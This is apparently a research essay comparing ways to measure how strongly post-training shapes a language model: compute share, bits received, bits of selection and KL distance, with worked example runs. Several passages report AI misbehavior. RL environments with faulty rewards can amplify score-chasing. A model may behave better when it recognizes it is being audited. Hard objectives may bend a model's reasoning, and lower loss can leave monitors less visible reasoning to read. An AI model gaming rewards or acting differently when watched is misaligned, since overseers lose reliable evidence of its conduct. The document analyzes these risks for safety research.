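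That conclusion is tentative because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift a loss measured per token. Mowshowitz also notes that the company acknowledged using only a small amount of text for the test.

### Kaplan's reply and the models with equal loss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 with the same kind of data for Claude. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it misses the gains from RL. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

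| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so their losses are not comparable. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in a public one. Comparing models within a family avoids the first problem and much of the second.

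From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, the score rose by about 27 points and the loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761. A limit on loss alone would also have ruled out GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base model, but Kourabi and Patel had reported eleven months earlier that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o's base. If so, the first three rows of the table come close to an experiment in which only post-training changes. They are good evidence that post-training can greatly change what a model can do while the quality of its pretraining stays the same.

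Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, have proposed a hypothesis that could explain this. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models differ in how well they use many output tokens as well as in how well they predict each one. Loss measures the prediction of single tokens. Capability tests let a model write thousands of tokens before it answers, so training it to use them well can raise its score while barely changing its loss. METR published the hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

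The same data don't show how much optimization pressure post-training put on these models' character. The index measures whether a model solves problems, so an honest model and a deceptive one would score the same if they solved equally many. Kaplan's comparison also gives no compute shares for any of the seven models. It shows that post-training added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, but not how many FLOP that took or whether a run a tenth the size with better tasks would have added as much.

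### The warning about riskier reinforcement learning

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. According to 机器之心, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes don't have to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. It is harder to make a capability score look worse, because the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

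The third objection is about how developers would respond to a cap. Kaplan expected them to apply very heavy RL to smaller, cheaper base models, and perhaps to slip ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan thought this could be more dangerous than improving the base model. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of giving rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intense optimization amplifies the resulting misbehavior, including a tendency to chase scores. Kaplan linked some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

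Anthropic supported the argument with scores for misaligned behavior from an automated audit, where lower is better. Four models that entered post-training at about the same time scored as follows, in order of increasing size and strength of the base model:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

These scores do concern dispositions, and they suggest that similar post-training can produce models with different characters when the base models differ, perhaps because a stronger base generalizes better from alignment training. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognized the audit. Anthropic gave no compute shares for the four models, so outsiders can't check whether misbehavior rises with post-training's share of compute.

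Pachocki's worry about stronger base models is also serious. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human or automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted this but argued that monitoring models would improve along with pretraining, and that limiting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted was riskier.

Both sides treat RL as able to change a model's character, so their disagreement doesn't support the idea that post-training applies only weak optimization pressure. But Kaplan's mechanism depends on both faulty rewards and heavy optimization. If a developer fixes a faulty environment and then trains on it for longer, this source of misbehavior disappears even though post-training's share of compute rises.

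### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points to McCandlish's clarification that the total includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov commented there that, because McCandlish said "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

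Most of these models would therefore fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower such thresholds to 10²⁵. Kaplan attributed the low totals to fast algorithmic progress, which has made total training compute a much worse guide to capability than loss. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use so much of it.

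McCandlish's statement sets an upper limit on the total compute used for pretraining and post-training but does not give the split between them. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be consistent with the statement whether its post-training compute share was 1% or 100%.

### Why a rising share need not mean rising pressure on character

Most of the growth in post-training has gone into teaching models to do work. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub for V3.2. They also describe companies that build copies of shopping and food-delivery sites, for about $20,000 each, where agents practice using a browser. Programming environments are in the highest demand. Only the consumer version of ChatGPT, among the OpenAI programs they describe, gets targeted post-training on behavior in addition to a mix of everything else.

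Suppose a developer puts one model through both Run B and a small stage like Run A, which teaches it to end medical answers with a warning. For the next model, the developer doubles the number of math and programming prompts in Run B, which raises the post-training compute share from 21% to 43%. The medical stage is unchanged and now makes up half as much of post-training. Someone who read the share as pressure on all behavior would conclude that the developer was pushing twice as hard on the model's medical answers.

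Longer tasks also raise the share. If Run B's rollouts had 80,000 tokens instead of 8,000, as an agent's might, its share under the rules of thumb would be 213% instead of 21%. The run would still have 160 million rollouts, each with a single pass-or-fail grade.

Developers can also move the boundary between the stages. Kourabi and Patel report that labs save the episodes agents produce during RL and reuse them in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the main post-training. If a developer counts mid-training as pretraining, the compute spent training on those episodes counts as pretraining too. Under the kind of cap that Kaplan feared, developers would instead count ordinary text prediction as RL. Either change could shift the share substantially even if the model saw the same data in the same order.

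Heavy RL can still harm a model's values. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warns that a model whose thoughts seem aligned at first can learn to bend them to reach the goal if it is trained enough on very hard objectives. Pachocki believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. In this account, the risk depends on both the amount of training and the difficulty of the objectives. The essay also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits advances in alignment methods, but it doesn't give either model's compute share.

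## Bits received from feedback and bits of selection

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. People discussing training use bits to measure two different quantities. Bits received measure how much information a model gets from the training signal. Bits of selection measure how improbable the model's results would have been without training. Either quantity can be large in a run where the other is small.

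### How much information feedback carries

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, whether the rollout has ten tokens or a million. It carries less when the result is predictable. If the policy passes with probability p, the average information in the result is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.08 bits at 1%. It is zero if the policy always passes or always fails. A rollout on a problem the policy solves 1% of the time therefore carries about a twelfth as much information as one on a problem it solves half the time, for the same number of FLOP.

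An average pass rate can overstate how much information the rewards carry. Run B starts at 40%, where the formula gives 0.97 bits per rollout. But if the policy always solved 40% of the problems and never solved the rest, the problem alone would determine every reward, and the rewards would carry no information. Real runs fall somewhere in between.

In RLHF, each preference comparison carries at most one bit. Suppose people compare 50,000 pairs of responses. The developer can use the resulting reward model to score a billion rollouts, but those scores contain at most 50,000 bits from the comparisons, plus any information about people that the reward model acquired in pretraining. Using more compute for rollouts can push the policy further toward responses the reward model scores highly, but it adds no information about what people want.

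In SFT, a token carries −log₂(p) bits of information, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.1% carries about 10. The total over a first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize it. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that this total is usually around 1 bit per token. At that rate, one of Run A's 500-token examples carries as much information as 500 pass/fail rewards for which passing and failing are equally likely.

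The same article derives the limit for RL from the form of the update. In a basic policy-gradient algorithm, each rollout produces an update that multiplies a direction, the change in parameters that would make the rollout more probable, by the advantage, a single number for how far the reward was above or below average. The direction depends only on the policy and the rollout, so all the update's information about the scorer's standards comes from the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about those standards. A reward with 32 grades instead of two would raise the limit from 1 bit to 5.

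This limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. Thinking Machines point out that an algorithm could learn much more from each episode if it also trained the model to predict observations from its environment.

### Information per FLOP

The philosopher Toby Ord counted bits this way in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay on the inefficiency of RL. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so seeing which one comes next gives a model at most about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimated that about 3 bits remain.

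Reasoning models of o1's generation probably generated more than 10,000 tokens per reward, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on tasks that take people an hour or more, Ord guessed a million tokens per reward. Ord concluded that the shift to RL had reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

To check the figure for pretraining, Ord estimated that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 30 trillion bits of storage, and that it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That leaves room for 3 bits per token, which agrees with the figure, but a network can't use all of its storage for knowledge. Thinking Machines cite research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate GPT-4 could store only 0.2 bits per token. Ord's main comparison still holds, because 0.2 bits is 2,000 times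 the limit for a 10,000-token rollout with a pass/fail reward.

The two example runs show a similar gap. Run B's 160 million rollouts carry at most 1.6 × 10⁸ bits. The run uses 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so each bit takes at least 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Run A's 2.5 million tokens carry about 2.5 × 10⁶ bits if the average surprise is 1 bit per token, so each bit takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. On that assumption, a bit in Run B takes at least 13,000 times as much compute as a bit in Run A.

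At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, the example base model received 3 × 10¹³ bits during pretraining. Run B used 21% as much compute as pretraining but received less than 1/180,000 as many bits. Its optimization pressure is therefore large if measured by compute but negligible if measured by bits received.

Ord warned that these numbers are upper bounds on what a model learns, and that it may learn far less. Bits also differ in value, and a bit that records whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task.

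Ord suggested that RL had worked so well despite its low information rate because scarce information limits the breadth of what a model learns rather than the depth. DeepMind's RL agents reached superhuman play at Go and at individual Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expected RL to bring large gains on the tasks developers chose and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. If Ord is right, RL can put very strong pressure on a few behaviors even at a low information rate.

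Ord later connected the low information rate to signs that RL's benefits grow slowly as developers add compute. A reader objected that a constant inefficiency can't explain slow growth. For example, if a test score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach any given score, then each tenfold increase in RL compute also adds 5 points.

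The line flattens only if the information per FLOP falls during training, which can happen when the pass rate approaches 100% or rollouts get longer. Ord agreed that the theory didn't have quite the right shape to explain the slow growth, but noted that R1's responses had lengthened fairly steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. The reader thought the effect was real but smaller than Ord had estimated, partly because developers can improve the supply of training problems.

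### How small an update can be

If RL gives a model so little information, a very small number of trainable parameters should be able to hold everything it learns. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and trains only the thin ones. The rank, which is the number of columns in one thin matrix and rows in the other, sets how many parameters are trained. At rank 1, Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable parameters instead of 8 billion.

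When Thinking Machines used RL to train this model on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and the harder MATH dataset, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole network on both. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so it could convey at most about 320,000 bits, far less than 3 million parameters can hold. In SFT, by contrast, low-rank LoRA kept up with full training at first but fell behind on larger datasets, apparently because it ran out of capacity.

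A repeat of the RL comparison used a larger, harder set of problems and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Progress was almost identical at every add-on size. With both small add-ons and full training, the model reasoned at greater length and began to backtrack and check its own work.

The article also counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That is about a hundredth of the number in Epoch AI's reconstruction, which helps explain why Epoch's compute estimate was too high. It also means that DeepSeek turned V3's base model into a strong reasoner with at most 5.3 million bits of reward, about two thirds of a megabyte.

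*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank the update much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, builds the change to each matrix out of fixed random matrices and trains only the weights that combine them. All the layers can share the same few weights, and in the smallest case the researchers trained only one.

The researchers applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, using the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The policy generated four rollouts per problem in each of three passes through the data, and a rollout earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one. They tried seven learning rates at each update size, averaged the results over three random seeds and reported the best rate.

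| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The run had 90,000 rollouts. At a pass rate of 76%, each reward carries about 0.8 bits, and this figure falls as accuracy rises, so the model received fewer than 72,000 bits. It kept far fewer, because the thirteen trained parameters, at 16 bits each, hold only 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Everything else the trained model needed to solve the problems was already in the original network.

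The size of the gain is less certain than the size of the update. Morris and colleagues also list an accuracy of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from another group's evaluation. Measured from that baseline, the gain would be under 4 points instead of 15, so part of the larger gain may reflect how the model was prompted or how its answers were extracted. Harder problems provide better evidence. The average score on six math tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the full gain, although the scores for the untrained and fully trained models again came from the other group.

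All of these tests were in mathematics. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and the researchers suggest that it already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. If so, the 208 bits didn't teach the model to reason, but they still made it answer correctly much more often.

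### Bits of selection

In the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimizer's strength by its results alone. The measure requires a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a baseline probability for each, which is its probability without optimization. The optimizer's strength in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the total baseline probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and an optimizer achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so the total is a quarter and the optimizer exerted 2 bits.

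For Run A, the natural baseline is the base model, and the ranking can place responses with the medical warning above those without it. The base model gives the warning on 1% of medical prompts, so a response that includes it represents −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits of selection. A response without the warning scores zero, because every possible response ranks at least as high. The trained model gives the warning 90% of the time, so it averages 6.0 bits per medical prompt, out of a maximum of 6.6.

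In Run B, the base model already passes 40% of the time, so a pass represents only 1.3 bits. The trained model passes 80% of the time and averages 1.1 bits.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Bits received | About 2.5 million | At most 160 million |
| FLOP per bit received | 6 × 10¹⁰ | At least 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Selection in one successful response | 6.6 bits | 1.3 bits |
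| Average selection before training | 0.07 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Average selection after training | 6.0 bits | 1.1 bits |

The averages cover medical prompts for Run A and math and programming problems for Run B. On those prompts, Run A added about 11 times as much selection as Run B, using less than a millionth of the combined compute that went into the base model and Run B's full RL budget.

Run B's average also hides large differences between problems. A pass represents 10 bits on a problem the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, but at most 0.15 bits on one it already solves 90% of the time.

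### Choosing the baseline and the ranking

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose we compare Run A's responses with strings of random tokens instead of the base model's responses. A string of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 8,300 bits to specify. If sensible medical answers vary by about 1 bit per token, only around 2⁵⁰⁰ of those strings are sensible answers, so producing one takes about 7,800 bits of selection. The warning adds 6.6 bits, less than 0.1% of that amount.

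This baseline makes pretraining seem to account for nearly all of the optimization, as the argument from a small compute share does. That is because the 7,800 bits measure the change from noise to sensible English. The base model is the right baseline for measuring how much Run A changed the model.

Choosing a baseline is much harder outside machine learning. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews Yudkowsky's measure and several alternatives, and a commenter on it argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem. For example, measuring how much optimization it takes to get a taco in a desert requires knowing how probable tacos are in deserts when nobody is trying to get one. This is largely not a problem for language models, because a base model is itself a probability distribution that researchers can sample from, although they still have to choose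 the prompts.

The ranking can mislead if people choose it after seeing the results. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so anyone can claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and exerted 30 bits of optimization to get it. Yudkowsky answered that a supposed goal has to improve predictions of further events enough to more than offset the complexity of assuming it. For a trained model, this means choosing the trait in advance, or finding it in one set of responses and testing for it in another.

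A harder case from the same comment thread involves two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first gets vastly more bits on Yudkowsky's measure. A close equivalent for language models is adding the sentence "End medical answers with this warning" to the prompt. If the model then complies 90% of the time, the average selection is 6.0 bits, the same as for Run A. This requires no training, and the behavior disappears when the developer deletes the sentence.

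This shows that bits of selection describe a change in results and leave out both the effort behind it and how long it lasts, though it doesn't refute the measure. Yudkowsky accepted that the measure leaves out effort. When a commenter on the 2008 essay objected that climbing a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many, he replied that this concerned effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. Another commenter later admitted confusing power with effort for years, and observed that people sometimes call the effort "pressure". That usage may be one reason compute share, a measure of effort, seems a natural measure of optimization pressure.

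Yudkowsky's measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Training a model to add a harmless warning and training it to deceive users both count as 6.6 bits if the behavior's probability rises from 1% to 100%. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. One version measures the share of the baseline's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with value measured relative to the worst possible outcome. It fails because adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening can push the score almost to zero. Another version converts values into probabilities, but doubling every value then doubles the number of bits, even though the preferences are the same.

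The sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, lists six reasonable conditions for a measure based on utility. For example, the score should not depend on the units of value, and it should be zero when training leaves expected value unchanged. It proves that only rescaled versions of expected utility satisfy all six. Yudkowsky's measure breaks the condition about unchanged value, which is why the untrained base model in Run B already averages 0.5 bits. Subtracting the baseline's average, as in the comparison of the two runs above, removes this problem for pass/fail traits.

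The sequel also presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, which drops the requirement that a measure be an average over individual outcomes. It measures optimization as the smallest change to the baseline distribution, in KL distance, that would achieve an equally good result on average. For a 1% behavior that becomes certain, this again comes to 6.6 bits. If a run also changed the tone of every answer for no benefit, the measure would not increase.

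A later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, addresses the related question of how far a system's behavior as a whole is directed toward a goal. Its measure works with a known utility function, a class of possible ones or just a set of variables, though its experiments are preliminary. None of this work has produced an agreed replacement for Yudkowsky's measure. For a single trait that a response either has or lacks, his simple measure is good enough, because responses within each group have no differences in value for it to ignore.

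### How a few received bits can change many responses

There is no fixed ratio between bits received from feedback and bits of selection. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a 2023 forum post, concludes that a single bit of knowledge can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization, but only where the world is already set up to allow it. For example, someone who learns a 50-bit password may gain control of an account that holds millions of bits of data, because other people have already built the account and made the password unlock everything in it.

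Similarly, pretraining has already taught the base model to recognize medical questions and write warnings, so Run A only has to connect the two. A 40-token English sentence could state the rule, which is about 120 bits at 3 bits per token. Most of the 2.5 million bits that Run A receives concern the wording of particular medical answers, not the rule.

Once the model has learned the rule, the model can apply it to every medical prompt, because the same parameters process them all. If users send a million such prompts, at 6.0 bits each, the total selection is 6 million bits, more than twice what the run received. The total can be larger because selection is counted every time the model follows the rule, though the feedback had to specify the rule only once. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers had to build only once but which had to optimize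 every game separately.

Rewards can be an efficient way to specify such a rule because they concern only success. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that pretraining delivers many bits about every detail of a text, most of which are noise for any particular task. A reward delivers only one bit, but it is about the task. The essay reports that RL often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps. Ten steps of Run B would carry at most 160,000 bits.

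Morris and colleagues describe the mechanism in more detail. A successful rollout contains many features that had nothing to do with its success, such as variable names. Across many rollouts, the helpful features appear more often in successes than in failures, so their effects on the parameters add up. The irrelevant features appear about equally often in both, so their effects tend to cancel. An SFT example has no failed attempt to compare it with, so the model has to learn the useful and irrelevant features together.

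Their experiment supports this explanation, since SFT did much worse than RL when only 13 parameters could change. But the comparison is confounded because the SFT runs used solutions from the dataset, while the RL runs used the model's own attempts. The researchers acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* states that repeated SFT on a model's own successful attempts also falls short of RL, which would be stronger evidence, but it doesn't present an experiment.

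### How many received bits can change nothing

Conversely, suppose the developer trains the model on 5,000 answers that the base model wrote to the same medical questions, without selecting or editing any. If the tokens still have an average surprise of 1 bit, the model receives the same 2.5 million bits as in Run A, for the same compute. But each token appears about as often as the model predicts, so the updates cancel on average. Apart from random drift, the model still gives the warning 1% of the time.

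Similarly, in RL, a reward set by a coin toss has a full bit of entropy but contains no information about which responses are better. Thinking Machines describes its count as an upper bound and notes that how much a policy learns depends on where it starts.

The starting point also limits what a few received bits can achieve. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that RL works on language models because pretraining has already brought them close to the desired behavior. Older RL systems that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen, so they needed enormous amounts of play. Developers now include examples of agents at work in mid-training, so that the policy has less to learn from rewards and succeeds often enough for them to be informative.

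Run A's behavior would be easy to train with RL for the same reason. Suppose a program rewards any medical answer that contains the warning, which the base model gives in about one of every 100 rollouts. At 500 tokens per rollout and Run B's 10 FLOP per parameter per token, 100 rollouts take 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of Run A's compute. If the base model instead gave the warning once in a billion answers, the first success would take around 5 × 10²² FLOP on average, more than a third of Run B's budget. The trained behavior would be the same in both cases, but the developer would need ten million times as much compute to find the first example to reinforce.

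## KL distance from the base model

Bits of selection measure how improbable one kind of response was before training. KL distance compares the trained model's whole probability distribution over responses with the base model's. For a single prompt, it is

KL(trained ‖ base) = Σ P_trained(y) × ln [P_trained(y) / P_base(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible response y. In other words, draw responses from the trained model, work out how many times more probable training has made each one, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every response the same probability. If the trained model always shows a behavior that the base model shows 1% of the time, the distance is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is the same quantity as 6.6 bits.

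Researchers can't sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the KL distance by sampling responses from the trained model and comparing the probabilities that it and the base model assign to them. This is one use of the reference model in Run B.

### Length, direction and prompts

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio of its probabilities under the trained and base models is a sum over tokens. The KL distance for whole responses is therefore the sum of the next-token distances along a response, averaged over the trained model's responses. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that this makes penalizing KL distance over whole responses equivalent to penalizing it token by token.

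Total KL distance tends to grow with response length because it sums the KL at each token. A shift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over a 500-token answer and 8 nats over one of Run B's 8,000-token rollouts. Some papers report the total and others the average per token, and for the same model these can differ by a factor of thousands.

KL distance also depends on the direction in which it is measured. KL(trained ‖ base) averages over the trained model's responses, so it leaves out those the model has stopped giving. Suppose the base model admits uncertainty in 1% of its answers and training eliminates this. KL(trained ‖ base) can then be as small as −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while KL(base ‖ trained) is infinite because the base model still gives answers that have zero probability under the trained model.

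*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) reports this asymmetry in a math model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL until just before its accuracy on a separate test began to fall, then continued with KL penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties greatly reduced KL(trained ‖ reference) but had much less effect on KL(reference ‖ trained). Moderate penalties only delayed the fall in accuracy, and the strongest one prevented it but also stopped further progress. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can settle on a few of the reference model's solution patterns and abandon the rest while incurring little KL penalty.

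The reference in that experiment was the best checkpoint so far, not the original base model. RLHF papers usually measure KL from the SFT model that the RL stage started with. Adding the distances from successive stages doesn't generally give the total distance from the base model, because KL isn't a distance in the ordinary geometric sense. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that two models can both be arbitrarily close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other.

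Finally, the choice of prompts to average over can decide which of two runs appears to have moved the model further.

### The distances of the two runs

We don't know the probability of every response in the example runs, but we can sort the responses into two groups, such as answers with and without the medical warning. Grouping responses never increases KL, so the KL computed over the groups is a lower bound on the full distance.

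On medical prompts, Run A raises the warning's frequency from 1% to 90%. Its distance is at least

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) = 3.8 nats

Only 1% of users' prompts are medical and Run A leaves the others unchanged, so the average over all prompts is 0.04 nats.

Run B raises the pass rate from 40% to 80%, which gives

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.6) = 0.33 nats

on math and programming problems. If the pass rates differ between problems, the true figure can only be higher.

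Counting only outcomes, Run A therefore moved the model about 11 times as far as Run B on the prompts each run was meant to affect. Averaged over all users' prompts, however, Run B moved the model farther if more than about 11% of those prompts are math or programming problems, even if it didn't change the model's responses to any other prompts. Run B's full distance may also be far larger than 0.33 nats, since slight changes in wording add up over 8,000 tokens.

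### The optimum under a KL penalty

When developers use a KL penalty, they choose a coefficient β and train the policy to maximize its average reward minus β times KL(trained ‖ base), taking the base model as the reference. The best possible policy has a simple form:

P*(y) = P_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

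β ln Z − β × KL(trained ‖ P*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when the policy equals P*, so P* is the optimum.

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). Run B's rise from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by 6, from 2:3 to 4:1, which corresponds to a β of 0.56. To raise the warning's frequency from 1% to 90%, as Run A did, RL would need to multiply the odds by 891, which corresponds to a β of 0.15. The base model, the reward and β determine the optimum, and compute affects only how close training gets to it.

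*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that practical RLHF only approximates this optimum, because no one can enumerate all responses. It adds that the penalty prevents the policy from giving a response with zero probability under the reference model. Language models rarely assign a response exactly zero probability, but a long response can be so improbable that training never samples it.

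Many RLVR recipes now omit the KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that this reason largely disappears when a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe, drops the penalty because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. The recipe in *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because a second copy of the model didn't fit in the memory of two chips.

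According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek kept a KL penalty for R1 but set its coefficient to only 0.001. Under the formula, training with that coefficient would multiply the odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The formula applies only roughly because R1's algorithm also rescales rewards, but a penalty this weak hardly limits the final pass rate.

A policy trained without a KL penalty still moves gradually. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a limit on the KL distance of a single step when the model trains on its own current rollouts, though the distance can still become large over many steps. *APO* (2025) reports that removing the penalty when training vision-language models made reasoning improve faster at first but lowered scores on general benchmarks.

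### How much a trait can change

Unlike a FLOP count, KL distance guarantees a limit on how much post-training can change the frequency of any yes/no trait. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies to post-training, the frequency can change by at most √(KL/2). The limit holds even for traits that nobody has thought to test. It also holds for averages over a set of prompts, if the KL distance is averaged over the same set.

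At a KL distance of 0.02 nats from the base model, no trait's frequency can change by more than 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50 points, and at 2 nats it is 100 points, which is no limit. A 500-token answer reaches 2 nats if it averages 0.004 nats per token.

Run B's KL of 0.33 nats would allow its pass rate to change by at most 41 points, and it rose by 40. Run A's KL of 3.8 nats on medical prompts puts no limit on how much the warning's frequency could change on those prompts. Averaged over all prompts, Run A's KL is 0.04 nats, which would allow a change of up to 14 points, but the warning's overall frequency rose by only 0.9 points.

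Above 2 nats, KL still limits how rare a behavior could have been in the base model if the trained model always shows it. Making a behavior with base probability q certain requires at least ln(1/q) nats, so 10 nats are enough for a behavior that the base model shows once in 22,000 responses. As with bits of selection, neither limit shows whether the trait that changed is harmless or dangerous.

The average distance can also be small even when the model's behavior on rare prompts has changed completely. If a model moves 20 nats from the base model on one prompt in 1,000 and stays the same on the rest, its average distance is 0.02 nats. On that one prompt, training could have made almost any behavior the model's usual response.

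### High reward at a small distance

For traits scored on a scale, how far the average score can rise for a given KL depends on how often the base model produces extreme scores. If the base model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL), according to Mroueh's bound. A rise of 10 standard deviations therefore requires a KL of at least 50 nats.

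A small KL distance from the base model does not guarantee a small gain in average reward if the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. Suppose a response's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². The base model then scores above a million about once in 10¹² responses. A policy that does so once in 100,000 responses, and otherwise copies the base model, has an average reward at least 10 higher, but its KL distance is only about 0.00015 nats.

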